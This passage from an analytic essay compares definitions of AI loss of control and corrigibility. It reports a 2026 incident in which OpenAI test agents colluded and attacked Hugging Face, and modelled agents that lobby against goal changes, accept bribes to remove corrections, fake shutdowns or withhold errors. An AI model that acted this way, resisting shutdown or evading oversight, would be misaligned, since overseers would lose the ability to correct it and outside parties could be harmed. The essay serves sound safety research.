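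The pharmacy's system must have what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings do to it, such as a supplier failing or demand doubling. Capacity has several dimensions, so a system that could order any amount of insulin but only counted the stock once a month would still lack requisite variety. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do given how people have set it up. If the rules forbid the pharmacy's system to pay for a courier, its ability to book one is of no use.

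Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. If the ordering system's target is low storage costs, it may run down the stock it is supposed to protect. The goals need to agree only where pursuing one affects the other. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to a delivery company if he practises after work.

Chin and colleagues hold that an entity needs all four aspects of control, and that it loses some control when any of them fails. They also hold that control is not binary. These claims are compatible because the definition is strict for each goal but graded across goals. For a goal g and a system s, they define a function f(g, s), whose value is "yes" if g is plausible and s can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of g if it has some system available for which the value is "yes". People have many goals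 at many levels, and they can be in control of some and not others. If the pharmacy has ten goals and can reliably achieve seven, it is partly in control overall.

One part of the formal account is too demanding. Chin and colleagues say that an entity is in control, without qualification, if it only ever sets plausible goals and only ever uses systems that can reliably achieve them. Read literally, this means that a company that once chose a hopeless target is not in control. Since they also say that no entity is immune to losing some control, it seems best to treat unqualified control as an ideal that entities can approach.

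In this account, strength in one aspect can partly make up for weakness in another, but only if each meets a minimum. Better forecasts would let the pharmacy keep a smaller reserve, but no reserve or budget would help if nobody counted the stock or noticed when it ran out. More of one aspect can also mean less of another. A driver with wide discretion copes better with a closed road but has more opportunities to serve his own ends, and operators face the same trade-off when they give an AI agent wide permissions. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people sometimes have to give up control at one level to keep it at another and calls this a "control paradox". A manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers may get the steps she asked for but no useful results. It would be hard to say whether she had more or less control without saying which goal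 she cared about.

Since control is about goals, people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence and journals overwhelmed by fake submissions. The AI systems involved don't have to be very capable, and they may be doing exactly what somebody asked. The definition is therefore very broad. A farmer who loses his harvest to hail has lost control in the same sense, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. This breadth makes the definition less useful for naming the specific danger that AI systems will stop obeying people. But the definition helps explain why that danger matters, since people mostly want to command AI systems in order to achieve other goals.

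Control without command requires more than a good record, however. The population in the earlier example gets its food from AI systems that nobody can direct. If those systems might change what they do next year, it is doubtful that the population gets its food *reliably*, even if it has never missed a meal. To be in control, it would need either good grounds for trusting the systems or another way to get food.

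The account is also useful for each of the four test cases. The clerk's managers are in control of getting quick decisions, because they want them and reliably get them, but nobody in the office is in control of getting the decisions right. The engineer can reliably stop a failing system only if a colleague warns him. The clerk could also act on a warning about a particular claim, but under time pressure she would do so less reliably, which helps to explain why the engineer seems closer to success.

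The people who run the silent agent control whether it operates, but not whether they correct its errors, because their control loop depends on information that the agent doesn't volunteer. The people who run the other agent lose control until it finishes its step. Losing control for a few seconds may not matter, but losing it for an afternoon probably would.

### Damage, recovery and influence

Researchers who study loss of control have graded different things, and the same event can be serious on one scale and trivial on another.

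Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has set in motion). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They call an event a "deviation" if it costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control costs more than that, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

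Their graph has two axes, but they had only one measurement to put on them. The scenarios said little about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the estimated cost for both. An event that costs D dollars gets a score of

100 × log(D) / log(550 trillion)

on each axis, which gives 62 for $1.4 billion and 71 for $30 billion, the cost of the mildest scenario. Every event therefore lies on the diagonal. Stix and colleagues consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, and that may be right. But the graph can't tell anyone how to compare a disaster that is over in an hour with a nuisance that lasts for decades, so it can't settle whether high severity makes up for low persistence.

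A deeper problem with measuring cost is that it measures the harm rather than the control. If an AI agent escaped from its developer completely and then did nothing, the cost would be close to zero and the event would count as a deviation. If operators lost control of part of a power grid for ten minutes at the wrong time, the cost could be enormous. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses a helpful distinction from safety engineering between a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and a loss, which is the harm itself. Losing control of an AI system is usually a hazard, although the paper notes that some people regard it as a harm in its own right. On either view, the escaped agent is a serious matter from the moment it escapes.

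The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to grading control itself. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition. The 2025 edition had said that there was no clear path to regaining control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses that wording. If the only way to stop an AI system were to cut off a whole country's electricity for a month, there would be a clear path to regaining control, so the older wording arguably wouldn't apply, but the new wording would.

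*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases response planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It supports the narrow definition because catastrophic cases need a different kind of response from other cases. It also points out that recovery could be impossible even if humanity survived, for instance if people were permanently marginalized.

People might also be marginalised without any emergency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps. These institutions now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for more than a century. If AI systems did the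 work instead, that money would go elsewhere, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to respond to what its citizens wanted. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, so Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to make each system do what its designers intend.

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may get richer every year, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues don't think wealth makes up for lost influence. They say humanity would have lost an enormous part of its potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. On Chin and colleagues' account, many individuals in such a world could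 still be in control of their everyday goals, while humanity as a whole was not in control of its future.

The forecast is much less secure than the concept. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the idea that small losses of personal autonomy add up to a change in society remains highly speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI systems eroded economies and governments, that erosion might also slow AI development, and the loss of influence could stop partway or reverse.

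A gradual loss is also different from a partial one. People could lose control slowly and end up with none, or lose a little of it overnight. The Singapore Consensus allows for the first case by including gradual change among the ways people could reach a point with no clear path to regaining control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, also from August, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably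 responsible, and then moved to contain them.

Under Stix and colleagues' definitions, the break-in's class depends on its cost. It would have to have cost about $1.4 billion to count as more than a deviation, which seems unlikely. If it cost less, they wouldn't call it a loss of control, a term they reserve for bounded and strict cases. But it is an awkward fit as a deviation, because they describe deviations as brief and simple to stop, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents had carried it out.

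It doesn't seem to meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* either. The agents were arguably outside anyone's control during the attack, but OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew, and nothing in these facts suggests that regaining control was impossible or extremely costly. The attack also wasn't gradual disempowerment, since a single break-in doesn't change how much influence people have over the economy or the state.

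Under Chin and colleagues' more detailed account, OpenAI lost control of one goal, testing its agents without harming anyone outside the test, and Hugging Face lost control of another, keeping intruders out of its systems. Most other people lost very little control. The account also places OpenAI's failure at least partly in the sensing step of the control loop. For several days the company was in much the same position as the engineer, because it could presumably have stopped its agents but didn't know it needed to.

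The tracking condition clearly failed, since the agents didn't respond to the strong reasons against attacking another company. The tracing condition is harder to judge. The agents' actions can be traced to people at OpenAI, but the condition also requires that someone there understood what the agents could do. The messages on the unauthorised board suggest that the staff didn't fully understand this.

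An event in which hundreds of AI agents attacked an outside company falls below the threshold for lost control in all three research definitions, which seems a little strange. Stix and colleagues set the threshold high because people may stop listening if researchers raise the alarm over every failure. But their term for anything below it, "deviation", covers both this attack and an AI shopping assistant that bought something without asking. Anyone who wants to learn from smaller failures before a large one happens will need finer distinctions among the failures below the threshold.

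### Where to draw the line

A critic could say that graded definitions only postpone the question people need to answer. A company deciding whether to shut down a profitable AI service gains little from learning that it has lost some control.

Part of the reply is that a scale can have several thresholds. The company might record every case in which an agent ignores an instruction, call for outside help if it can't stop an agent within an hour, and shut down the whole service if it can't stop one within a day. A yes-or-no definition would set the same threshold for all three decisions, although they call for different amounts of caution.

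The mildest of the 12 scenarios costs more than 20 times as much as the $1.4 billion threshold, so Stix and colleagues could have put the line at $10 billion, or at the $100 million that the same US assessment uses for floods and hurricanes, and sorted all 12 in the same way. The scenarios are therefore no reason to prefer $1.4 billion, but the choice can matter for real incidents. One that cost $5 billion would change class if the line moved to $10 billion. Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of concrete scenarios below the threshold that the term doesn't apply there. This is weak evidence, since people who write about AI disasters mostly want to warn about big ones.

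The critic's objection about timing is stronger. Nobody knows what an event has cost until the damage is done, so operators can't use a threshold in dollars to decide when to act. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which the moment people lose control is hard to identify, especially in advance. Operators need a threshold they can check while there is still time to act, such as whether the agent still stops when they tell it to.

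A strict definition doesn't remove the problem. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide, in context, what counts as "reliably" achieving it. A chemical company might decide that stopping its AI system nine times out of ten is reliable enough, and it would then be in control by its own standard. People living next to the plant would probably want a much higher figure, and the definition doesn't specify whose figure should count.

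Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case, because each year may look much like the one before, and there may never be a particular day when it makes sense to object. If labour's share of the American economy fell from 60 per cent to 58, and then to 56, people might get used to each new figure. A government could decide now to review its policies if the share falls below 50 per cent. The threshold would be arbitrary, since 49 per cent is hardly worse than 51, but it would give people a definite occasion to act.

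## A list of requirements or one underlying property: definitions of corrigibility

Even an operator with authority, a clear display and a working stop button depends on the AI system not to interfere. An agent will usually make more progress toward its goal if it stays on and keeps that goal, so a capable agent may have a reason to disable the button or talk people out of pressing it. Corrigibility is whatever makes an agent accept correction instead. Some researchers define it by listing what a corrigible agent does. Others think these behaviors all come from a single disposition, and that a definition should describe that disposition.

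### The two lists of 2015

Soares and colleagues wrote two lists, and later writers have drawn on both. The informal list has the four signs already mentioned: accepting correction, not manipulating or deceiving, repairing safety measures, and preserving people's ability to make corrections. The formal list is about a narrower problem, an agent with a shutdown button. This agent maximises a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score. Its designers have one function for normal work and another for shutting down, and they want to combine the two into a single function U. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates the five requirements that U must meet:

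1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the pressing.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

The informal list describes what people would want from a whole agent in the real world, while the formal list describes what a score has to reward in a model whose only safety device is a button. The formal list omits deception and repair, probably because they are hard to express in such a model, and adds two requirements.

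One addition is the ban on causing shutdown. A designer can stop an agent from resisting shutdown by giving it points for shutting down, but the number of points has to be right. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and earns 2 points for every petrol car, until people press a button that makes it switch to electric cars. If each electric car earns 1.5 points, the agent lobbies people to press the button later, and if each earns 2.5, it lobbies them to press it sooner. Of the values he tried, only exactly 2 points produced no lobbying. The other addition, pursuing the normal goal, excludes agents that are safe only because they do nothing.

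Neither list is a strict definition. Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible agent does "at least" the things on the informal list, so these are necessary conditions but may not be sufficient. The necessary conditions have also changed. A later list, usually attributed to their co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats repairing safety measures as part of a stronger form of corrigibility, since people might not want an AI system that actively helps with its own shutdown.

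Like strict definitions of oversight, lists of requirements let people check each item and see what to fix. The items mostly concern behaviour, so nobody has to determine what is going on inside the system. If people can also state the items mathematically, they may be able to prove that a design meets them, or that meeting them has some benefit.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt went furthest in proving such a benefit. In their model of a shutdown problem, the agent acts, the human then decides whether to request shutdown, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system either stops or doesn't, which helps or harms the human. They separate obeying from stopping because an obedient agent might have built copies of itself that keep running.

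They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it created have stopped. The "do" means that the condition covers a request from any cause, including one that the human would never in fact have made.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever the human's information implies that carrying on would be worse, in expectation, than stopping.
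- Caution: the human's expected utility if the agent stops is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

They prove that any agent that meets all three requirements has an expected utility for the human of at least zero. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does so. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, which caution guarantees isn't harmful.

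For example, suppose that another hour with a chatbot is worth 4 to half its users and −6 to the other half, and that stopping is worth 0 to everyone. If nobody stops, the average is −1. If the second half notice the harm and ask the chatbot to stop, and it does, the average is 2. The average stays at −1 if they don't notice the harm or the chatbot ignores them. It also stays at −1 if the chatbot has made itself so indispensable that stopping is worth −8 to everyone, because the second half would then prefer to continue. In this example, even a fully obedient chatbot can't raise the average above −1 if vigilance or caution is missing.

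The definition does let a human who knows little about the agent's plans compensate by requesting shutdown very often, or even every time, and still count as vigilant. A better-informed human can be vigilant with fewer requests, and so get more use out of the agent.

Carey and Everitt compare their conditions with the informal list. Obedience covers shutting down and stopping subagents. Vigilance and caution prevent the agent from avoiding shutdown through deception, threats or withholding information. But the conditions still allow other kinds of manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might have no reason to stop it, because people would be better off on balance. Soares and colleagues would presumably not call that agent corrigible.

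This gap exists because the definition concerns behaviour and its consequences, while the informal list says that the agent should not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive. Carey and Everitt accept that definitions based on intention have some appeal, but they chose behaviour because people can test it without seeing inside the agent or assuming that it maximises a utility function. A definition based on intention would first need a formal account of intention.

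This choice also makes shutdown instructability a joint property of an agent and a particular human. The same software could have the property with an attentive operator and lack it with a distracted one. That is reasonable for a safety certificate, which should cover the conditions of use, but odd for a disposition, since we don't usually think a person becomes less honest when the listener stops paying attention.

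The definition does separate being under control from merely producing good results. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. Because it has worked out what the user really wants, it still shuts down whenever it should. They call this "shutdown alignment". The user gets the right result, but not because the chatbot obeyed the request.

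### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, turns the list into a design by giving the agent five separate objectives in strict order:

1. Deference: wait for the human's answer before acting.
2. Switch access: leave the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
4. Low impact: avoid actions that close off future options.
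5. The task: do the job that the human wants.

The agent multiplies its score on each of the five objectives by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are far enough apart that success on a lower-ranked objective can't make up for failure on a higher-ranked one, although two ways of doing the task can still compete within the fifth objective. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10, and that any irreversible act loses at least half of the low-impact points. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without waiting moves the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 146 points. The most an agent could gain by it on truthfulness, impact and the task combined is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145.

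Nayebi proves that in a single round of a simple game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and only then to pursue the task. If the agent makes small errors in learning its objectives or in planning, the probability of a violation stays below a limit proportional to the error. The human in this game is what Baum and Laux would call a gate, since nothing happens until she answers. The usefulness of the agent's deference therefore depends on the quality of her answers.

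Nayebi formalizes this point by proving that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can meet the requirements and do harm, for instance because the human approves everything, as the clerk might. Another agent can do a great deal of good while ignoring its off switch. This result is consistent with Carey and Everitt's theorem because their definition includes vigilance and caution, which Nayebi's requirements leave out. When Nayebi adds both as assumptions about the human and the situation, the benefit follows by Carey and Everitt's proof. They disagree about whether the human's competence belongs in the definition of corrigibility. Leaving it out seems better for a term meant to describe the agent, as long as nobody takes "corrigible" to mean "safe".

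An exact definition can also change the original idea. In the single-round game, an assistant gets full marks for truthfulness if every statement it makes is true, so one that makes no statements also gets full marks. The switch objective penalises any increase or decrease in the expected chance that the switch works. Taken literally, it would penalise an agent for repairing a broken switch, even though such repairs are among the requirements in the informal 2015 list.

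Nayebi also argues against a single objective. He proves that if an agent simply maximises one stream of reward, no choice of reward can satisfy all five formal requirements across a class of situations. In these situations, shutdown yields no reward, tampering with the reward yields more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophes yield some reward. This is a good reason not to rely on an ordinary task reward. It is weaker evidence against a single underlying property, because the theorem assumes that catastrophes and tampering are rewarded. Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single total, but one that gives safety enough weight.

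### An agent that meets the requirements and still lobbies

Holtman designed an agent to meet the five formal requirements and found that he needed a sixth. In the car factory, an outside process was going to destroy the electric production line, and the agent could prevent this by giving up one car. It did not, because before the button press it planned as if nobody would ever press the button, so it had no use for electric cars. Holtman therefore added the requirement that U give the agent a reason to maintain the equipment it will need after the press.

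Holtman calls the same habit of planning "bureaucratic blindness" in a follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. In one simulation, the agent interrupts production to build new petrol-car equipment just before people tell it to stop making petrol cars, and never uses the equipment. He compares this to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under a failing policy until the day the policy changes. The blindness is wasteful, but it also keeps the agent from spending resources on changing people's minds.

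In the follow-up paper's example, a petrol car earns the agent 2 points before people change its goal and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The factory can build ten cars per step, or nine while the agent lobbies to delay the change. Lobbying loses the agent 2 points per step, but each step of delay gains it up to 10, so without a correction it lobbies. Holtman's correction gives the agent a bonus at the moment of the change, equal to the score it could have expected under the old goal minus the score it can expect under the new one. If these were 200 and 100, the bonus would be 100, and the agent would expect 200 whether or not people changed its goal. With the correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the lobbying strengths Holtman tried.

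Then he made the people in the model slightly more realistic. If they changed the agent's goal and the factory kept building petrol cars, they would conclude that something was broken and, after three steps, attack the factory and disable the petrol line. The corrected agent does switch to electric cars, so the attack never happens. But to calculate its bonus, the agent has to work out how well it would have done if it had kept building petrol cars after the change, and in that scenario the people do attack. This shrinks the bonus, so the agent loses out from the change and delaying it becomes worthwhile.

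The agent lobbied when each lobbying action could delay the decision by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step. Weaker agents didn't lobby because the delay wasn't worth the effort. Agents that could delay the decision by a full step or more didn't lobby either, apparently because in the imaginary future they could keep putting off the attack. Holtman finds it encouraging that the problem disappears in the most powerful agents, but an agent on its way to becoming powerful might have to pass through the range in which it lobbies.

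In the revised version of the first paper, Holtman says that this agent provably satisfies all the requirements considered there but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like. The second requirement already forbids giving the agent a reason to prevent the button press, and Holtman cites it when he calls the uncorrected lobbying agent non-corrigible, so the shortfall doesn't show that the list needs a seventh requirement. What he proved seems to be narrower than the requirement's wording. According to Holtman, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the signal inside its computer, but it isn't indifferent to what people will do after they send the signal.

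The word "provably" needs some care for two other reasons. Holtman doesn't prove the fourth requirement in full. His agent has no reason to make sure people can stop a subagent that builds only petrol engines, because its score counts only finished cars. He assumes that agents will usually prefer subagents they can control. The proofs also exclude hostile surroundings. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent petrol cars in return for removing its correction, and the agent accepts a bribe of six. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing its own goals raises the bribe it would accept to about 5,000 cars. But with that penalty, the agent would also hand over two cars to anyone who threatened to change its goals, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

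### Stopping only when it matters

Thorstad instead asks for less. He replaces the button with any request to shut down, and ties the requirements to circumstances C. The agent must shut down on request in C, must not try to prevent such requests in C, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Because he is interested in arguments about existential risk, he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

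An agent could meet these requirements and still refuse to stop halfway through tidying a spreadsheet. That is acceptable for Thorstad's purpose, which is to assess whether people who expect a catastrophe have shown that a dangerous agent would be hard to stop. But the requirements would be a poor guide for building an agent. An agent that obeys only in catastrophic circumstances has to recognise them, and people may want to switch it off because its judgement is faulty. Making the agent stop whenever it is told to is the simplest way to ensure that it stops when it matters.

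Thorstad also asks, more generally, what sort of preference a corrigible agent has. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picked something up on a walk and dropped it when asked. The dog would rather eat it than not, but he apparently also has a preference that depends on the request. An agent with such a preference would care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself, so one of Thornley's assumptions might not hold for it. Supporters of a single underlying property have something similar in mind.

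### The case for one property

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an online encyclopedia entry usually attributed to Yudkowsky, describes an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers think about it. Like them, it would believe that it is unfinished, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it shouldn't do anything drastic without asking. If it calculated that some extreme action was an excellent idea, it would treat the result as a possible sign of a design error and check with the programmers.

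Ordinary uncertainty about its goals wouldn't have the same effect. An agent that is 60 per cent sure of one goal and 40 per cent sure of another can go straight ahead with whatever scores best on average. If it believes that the programmers know the right answer, it may take them apart and study them molecule by molecule. Such an agent lacks something like humility, the recognition that its whole method of weighing options might be wrong in a way it can't calculate.

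The entry suggests that this attitude might have a compact core, which would be the same whether humans, aliens or another AI were building the corrigible AI. If so, corrigibility would be much easier to specify than human values, and would avoid most of the value judgements that vigilance depends on.

The alignment researcher Max Harms has developed the idea furthest. He describes a corrigible agent as one that cautiously treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal, the person it works for, to fix its flaws and mistakes. He claims that this aim alone produces obedience, caution, willingness to accept shutdown and modification, transparency, and low impact. The agent is transparent because the principal can't find its mistakes if she can't see what it is thinking. It keeps its impact low because she can't later correct effects that are large and permanent. It is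 less obvious why the agent would obey a command to fetch an apple, since doing so doesn't seem to fix any flaw. Harms replies that a command corrects what the agent would otherwise have done, and that an agent that ignored it would leave the principal with less power over its behaviour.

One of his examples shows how this aim differs from serving the principal's interests. Alice is sad, and her agent knows that ice cream cheers her up. She sends it to buy groceries, and a sale leaves it with some spare money. An agent that pursued her values would probably buy ice cream, and many people would prefer that agent as long as it was right about what they wanted. A corrigible agent wouldn't buy any, because she hadn't asked for it, and spending her money based on its own theory of what she wants would take a decision away from her.

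If corrigibility is a single property, an agent that has most of it might help people supply the rest, since an agent that wants people to fix its flaws should count imperfect corrigibility as one of them. Harms thinks that almost-corrigible agents might therefore become more corrigible over time, as their developers find problems and the agents cooperate. If corrigibility is instead a list of five requirements, an agent that meets four may have no interest in meeting the fifth. For example, it may shut down on command and never lie, but have no interest in acquiring a tendency to repair safety measures. Harms also sees an opposing effect even if there is a single property, since an agent that gets better at pursuing goals may get better at protecting them. He doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger.

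Nobody has stated the property exactly, which is the weakness of this position. Harms proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility and later said it had failed badly. This doesn't refute him, because people can recognise a concept long before they can define it. But it makes the comparison a little unfair to the lists. We can find the gaps in Holtman's and Nayebi's definitions because they wrote them down precisely, while a description in ordinary English can always seem to cover the next case.

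### What "crisp" means

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives a different reason for thinking that corrigibility is a real division among behaviours rather than a miscellaneous list. He calls the division "crisp", at least among systems that their human judges rate highly.

Suppose a cleaner breaks a valuable vase. If she admits it, her employer will think reasonably well of her. If she says less or lies clumsily, he will think worse of her. If she hides the damage so well that he never notices, he will think best of her. Honesty and perfect deception both get good ratings, while the options between them get bad ones. The same pattern appears if someone asks an AI system to turn itself off. It can shut down, resist in ways that people notice and dislike, or fake the shutdown perfectly.

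By "crisp", Christiano means that the well-rated behaviours fall into two separate groups with a gap between them. Tallness isn't crisp, but it would be if there were no adults between 160 and 180 centimetres, because drawing the line at 165 or 175 would then sort people the same way. A learning system could also pick up a crisp distinction relatively easily, because many boundaries would sort the cases correctly.

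The gap may exist only because the example arranges the options along a line. Real plans vary in thousands of ways at once, and there might be a path from honesty to deception on which every step gets a good rating. An assistant could start by leaving out details that its user finds boring, then leave out details that would upset him, and eventually leave out whatever would make him intervene. Christiano admits that he can't specify a space of behaviours in which the two groups are disconnected, but he thinks that a good rating that reflects what happened differs in kind from one that depends on the judge not knowing what happened. This is plausible, but the difference is in why the ratings are good, which the people giving them can't see.

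Christiano and Harms partly agree, but they differ on how a system would become corrigible. Christiano tends to think that corrigibility will emerge in systems trained to satisfy people's preferences, while Harms thinks that developers have to aim at it directly and put it above every other goal. Other researchers suspect that the word covers various properties rather than one, and that their only connection is that they would make a powerful system less likely to kill everyone.

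### Lists as separate protections

Yudkowsky is on both sides of the dispute. Years after the 2015 paper, he published a work of fiction containing a list of more than a dozen principles for building a powerful but limited system in a hurry. The system should work only on tasks that are limited in space, time and effort. It should look for adequate solutions rather than the best ones, and prefer ordinary methods to exotic ones. It should leave vital steps to its operators if they can do them, and include an off switch in everything it builds. It should also avoid modelling other minds in detail.

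Christiano was unimpressed by lists of principles such as "shuts down when asked", because he wanted to know what features of a system would lead it to shut down. His complaint applies more to the 2015 lists than to Yudkowsky's. Soares and colleagues mostly list things that a corrigible agent would do, while Yudkowsky mostly lists design restrictions that would limit the damage even if the agent's attitude to its operators turned out to be wrong. Someone who thinks corrigibility is a single underlying property can consistently want these restrictions too.

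The two approaches can conflict. An agent that asks what its operators would want if they understood its design has to think about their minds, but under the list it should avoid doing so in detail. Yudkowsky's last entry is the single property, a general understanding of corrigibility from which an agent could work out protections its builders had forgotten. The experts in his story consider it the most elegant item on the list and the hardest to pin down, and none of them would try to build it in a hurry.

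Arbital similarly warns that an AI system could seem to have the central principle while it was less capable than people, then apply it in some extreme and unforeseen way once it became more capable. The entry therefore recommends many specific protections, such as a reliable suspend button and conservative planning, with the central principle as a second line of defence.

The reasoning is the same as in engineering, which is where Holtman got the idea of combining safety layers that fail in different ways. If four protections each fail independently one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But if all four depend on the same disposition, and it is absent one time in ten, they fail together one time in ten. One critic of Harms likewise wanted low impact as a separate requirement, in case an agent decided for some strange reason that killing his parents would make it more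 corrigible.

A supporter of Harms's approach replied that the principal can get the same protection by giving standing orders. If she tells a corrigible agent to always be honest and to keep its impact low, it will do both because she said so. But these orders are only as reliable as the agent's disposition to follow them, so they don't provide the independent protection the critic wanted.

The argument for independence has limits too. If developers train one neural network to defer, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, a single flaw in the training could damage all three behaviors. A list of five requirements provides five layers of protection only if they can fail separately. An off switch that cuts the power is more independent of the network's training than a second trained habit would be.

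Training also creates a difficulty for defining corrigibility as a single property. Developers can't install Harms's property directly, so they would have to train an agent on examples of obedience, transparency and the rest. Harms admits that the agent might learn only a mixture of separate aims that happen to fit the examples. It would then have a list of tendencies that nobody had written or put in order of priority.

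### The silent agent and the delaying agent

We can apply the competing definitions to the two agents from the test cases: the one that stops on command but never reports its errors unprompted, and the one that does report them but may finish a step before stopping.

| Definition | Silent agent | Delaying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Informal list of 2015 | Passes, unless it keeps quiet about a broken safety measure | Doubtful, because it puts off the shutdown |
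| Formal list of 2015 | Passes, if it isn't silent in order to avoid the button | Depends on how the designers define shutting down |
| Carey and Everitt | Fails, unless people can find the errors themselves | Fails if stopping is harmful on average, or if a late stop doesn't count |
| Nayebi | Can pass | Fails |
| Thorstad | Passes | Passes, unless the step would lead to catastrophe |
| One underlying property | Doubtful, and worse if the silence is deliberate | Depends on the reason for the delay |

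The silent agent does well on most of the lists, which is a flaw in them, because operators can't correct errors they never hear about. Even Nayebi's truthfulness objective doesn't help, since an agent that says nothing satisfies it. A list could add a duty to report errors, but only if somebody noticed it was missing. Harms's account doesn't need this addition, because an agent that wanted people to fix its flaws would tell them what the flaws were.

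The silent agent may still have the disposition, however. It might be unable to recognise its own errors, or its operators might have told it to keep its reports short. If it starts reporting errors as soon as someone asks, its silence was probably due to a gap in its instructions. If it agrees to report them and then still leaves some out, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the disposition.

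The definitions divide differently over an agent that delays shutdown because stopping immediately would be dangerous. In the formal list, the designers supply the function that defines shutting down, so they could include "finish any step that is dangerous to interrupt", and the agent would be obeying when it delayed. If the agent invented that exception itself, it would be disobeying, although an observer might see the same behaviour. Nayebi's order of priority rules out the exception because it ranks deference first and avoiding damage fourth. Stopping immediately will look wrong when the agent is halfway through moving a patient from one ventilator to another, but right when the agent has misjudged the danger.

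On the single-property view, the agent's corrigibility depends on how it responds when its operators correct it about the delays. They could tell it that its last three delays were unnecessary and that it should stop at once in such cases from now on. If the agent accepted this, it would only have had a mistaken idea of danger, which they could fix. But if it kept finding new reasons to finish its step, it would be protecting its own judgement from them, and its candid reports about other errors wouldn't make up for that.

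### What would favour a single property

Finding that the signs of corrigibility usually occur together wouldn't be enough to show that they come from one underlying property. Developers who train a system to accept shutdown generally also train it to be honest, so the two would occur together even if they were unrelated inside the system.

Generalisation would be better evidence of a single underlying property. Suppose developers trained an agent only to accept shutdown and explain its plans, and it then began, without further training, to report broken safety measures and ensure that people could stop its subagents. The second pair of behaviours doesn't resemble the first on the surface, so it would be hard to explain without something that connects them. If each behaviour needed its own training, and agents kept failing on any the developers had left out, a list of requirements would be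 the better description.

Researchers could also look for the underlying property inside the system. A good candidate would be an internal feature whose removal made the agent resist shutdown, hide its errors and build unstoppable subagents, but left its other abilities intact. If a different feature controlled each of these behaviours, corrigibility would look more like a collection of separate habits.

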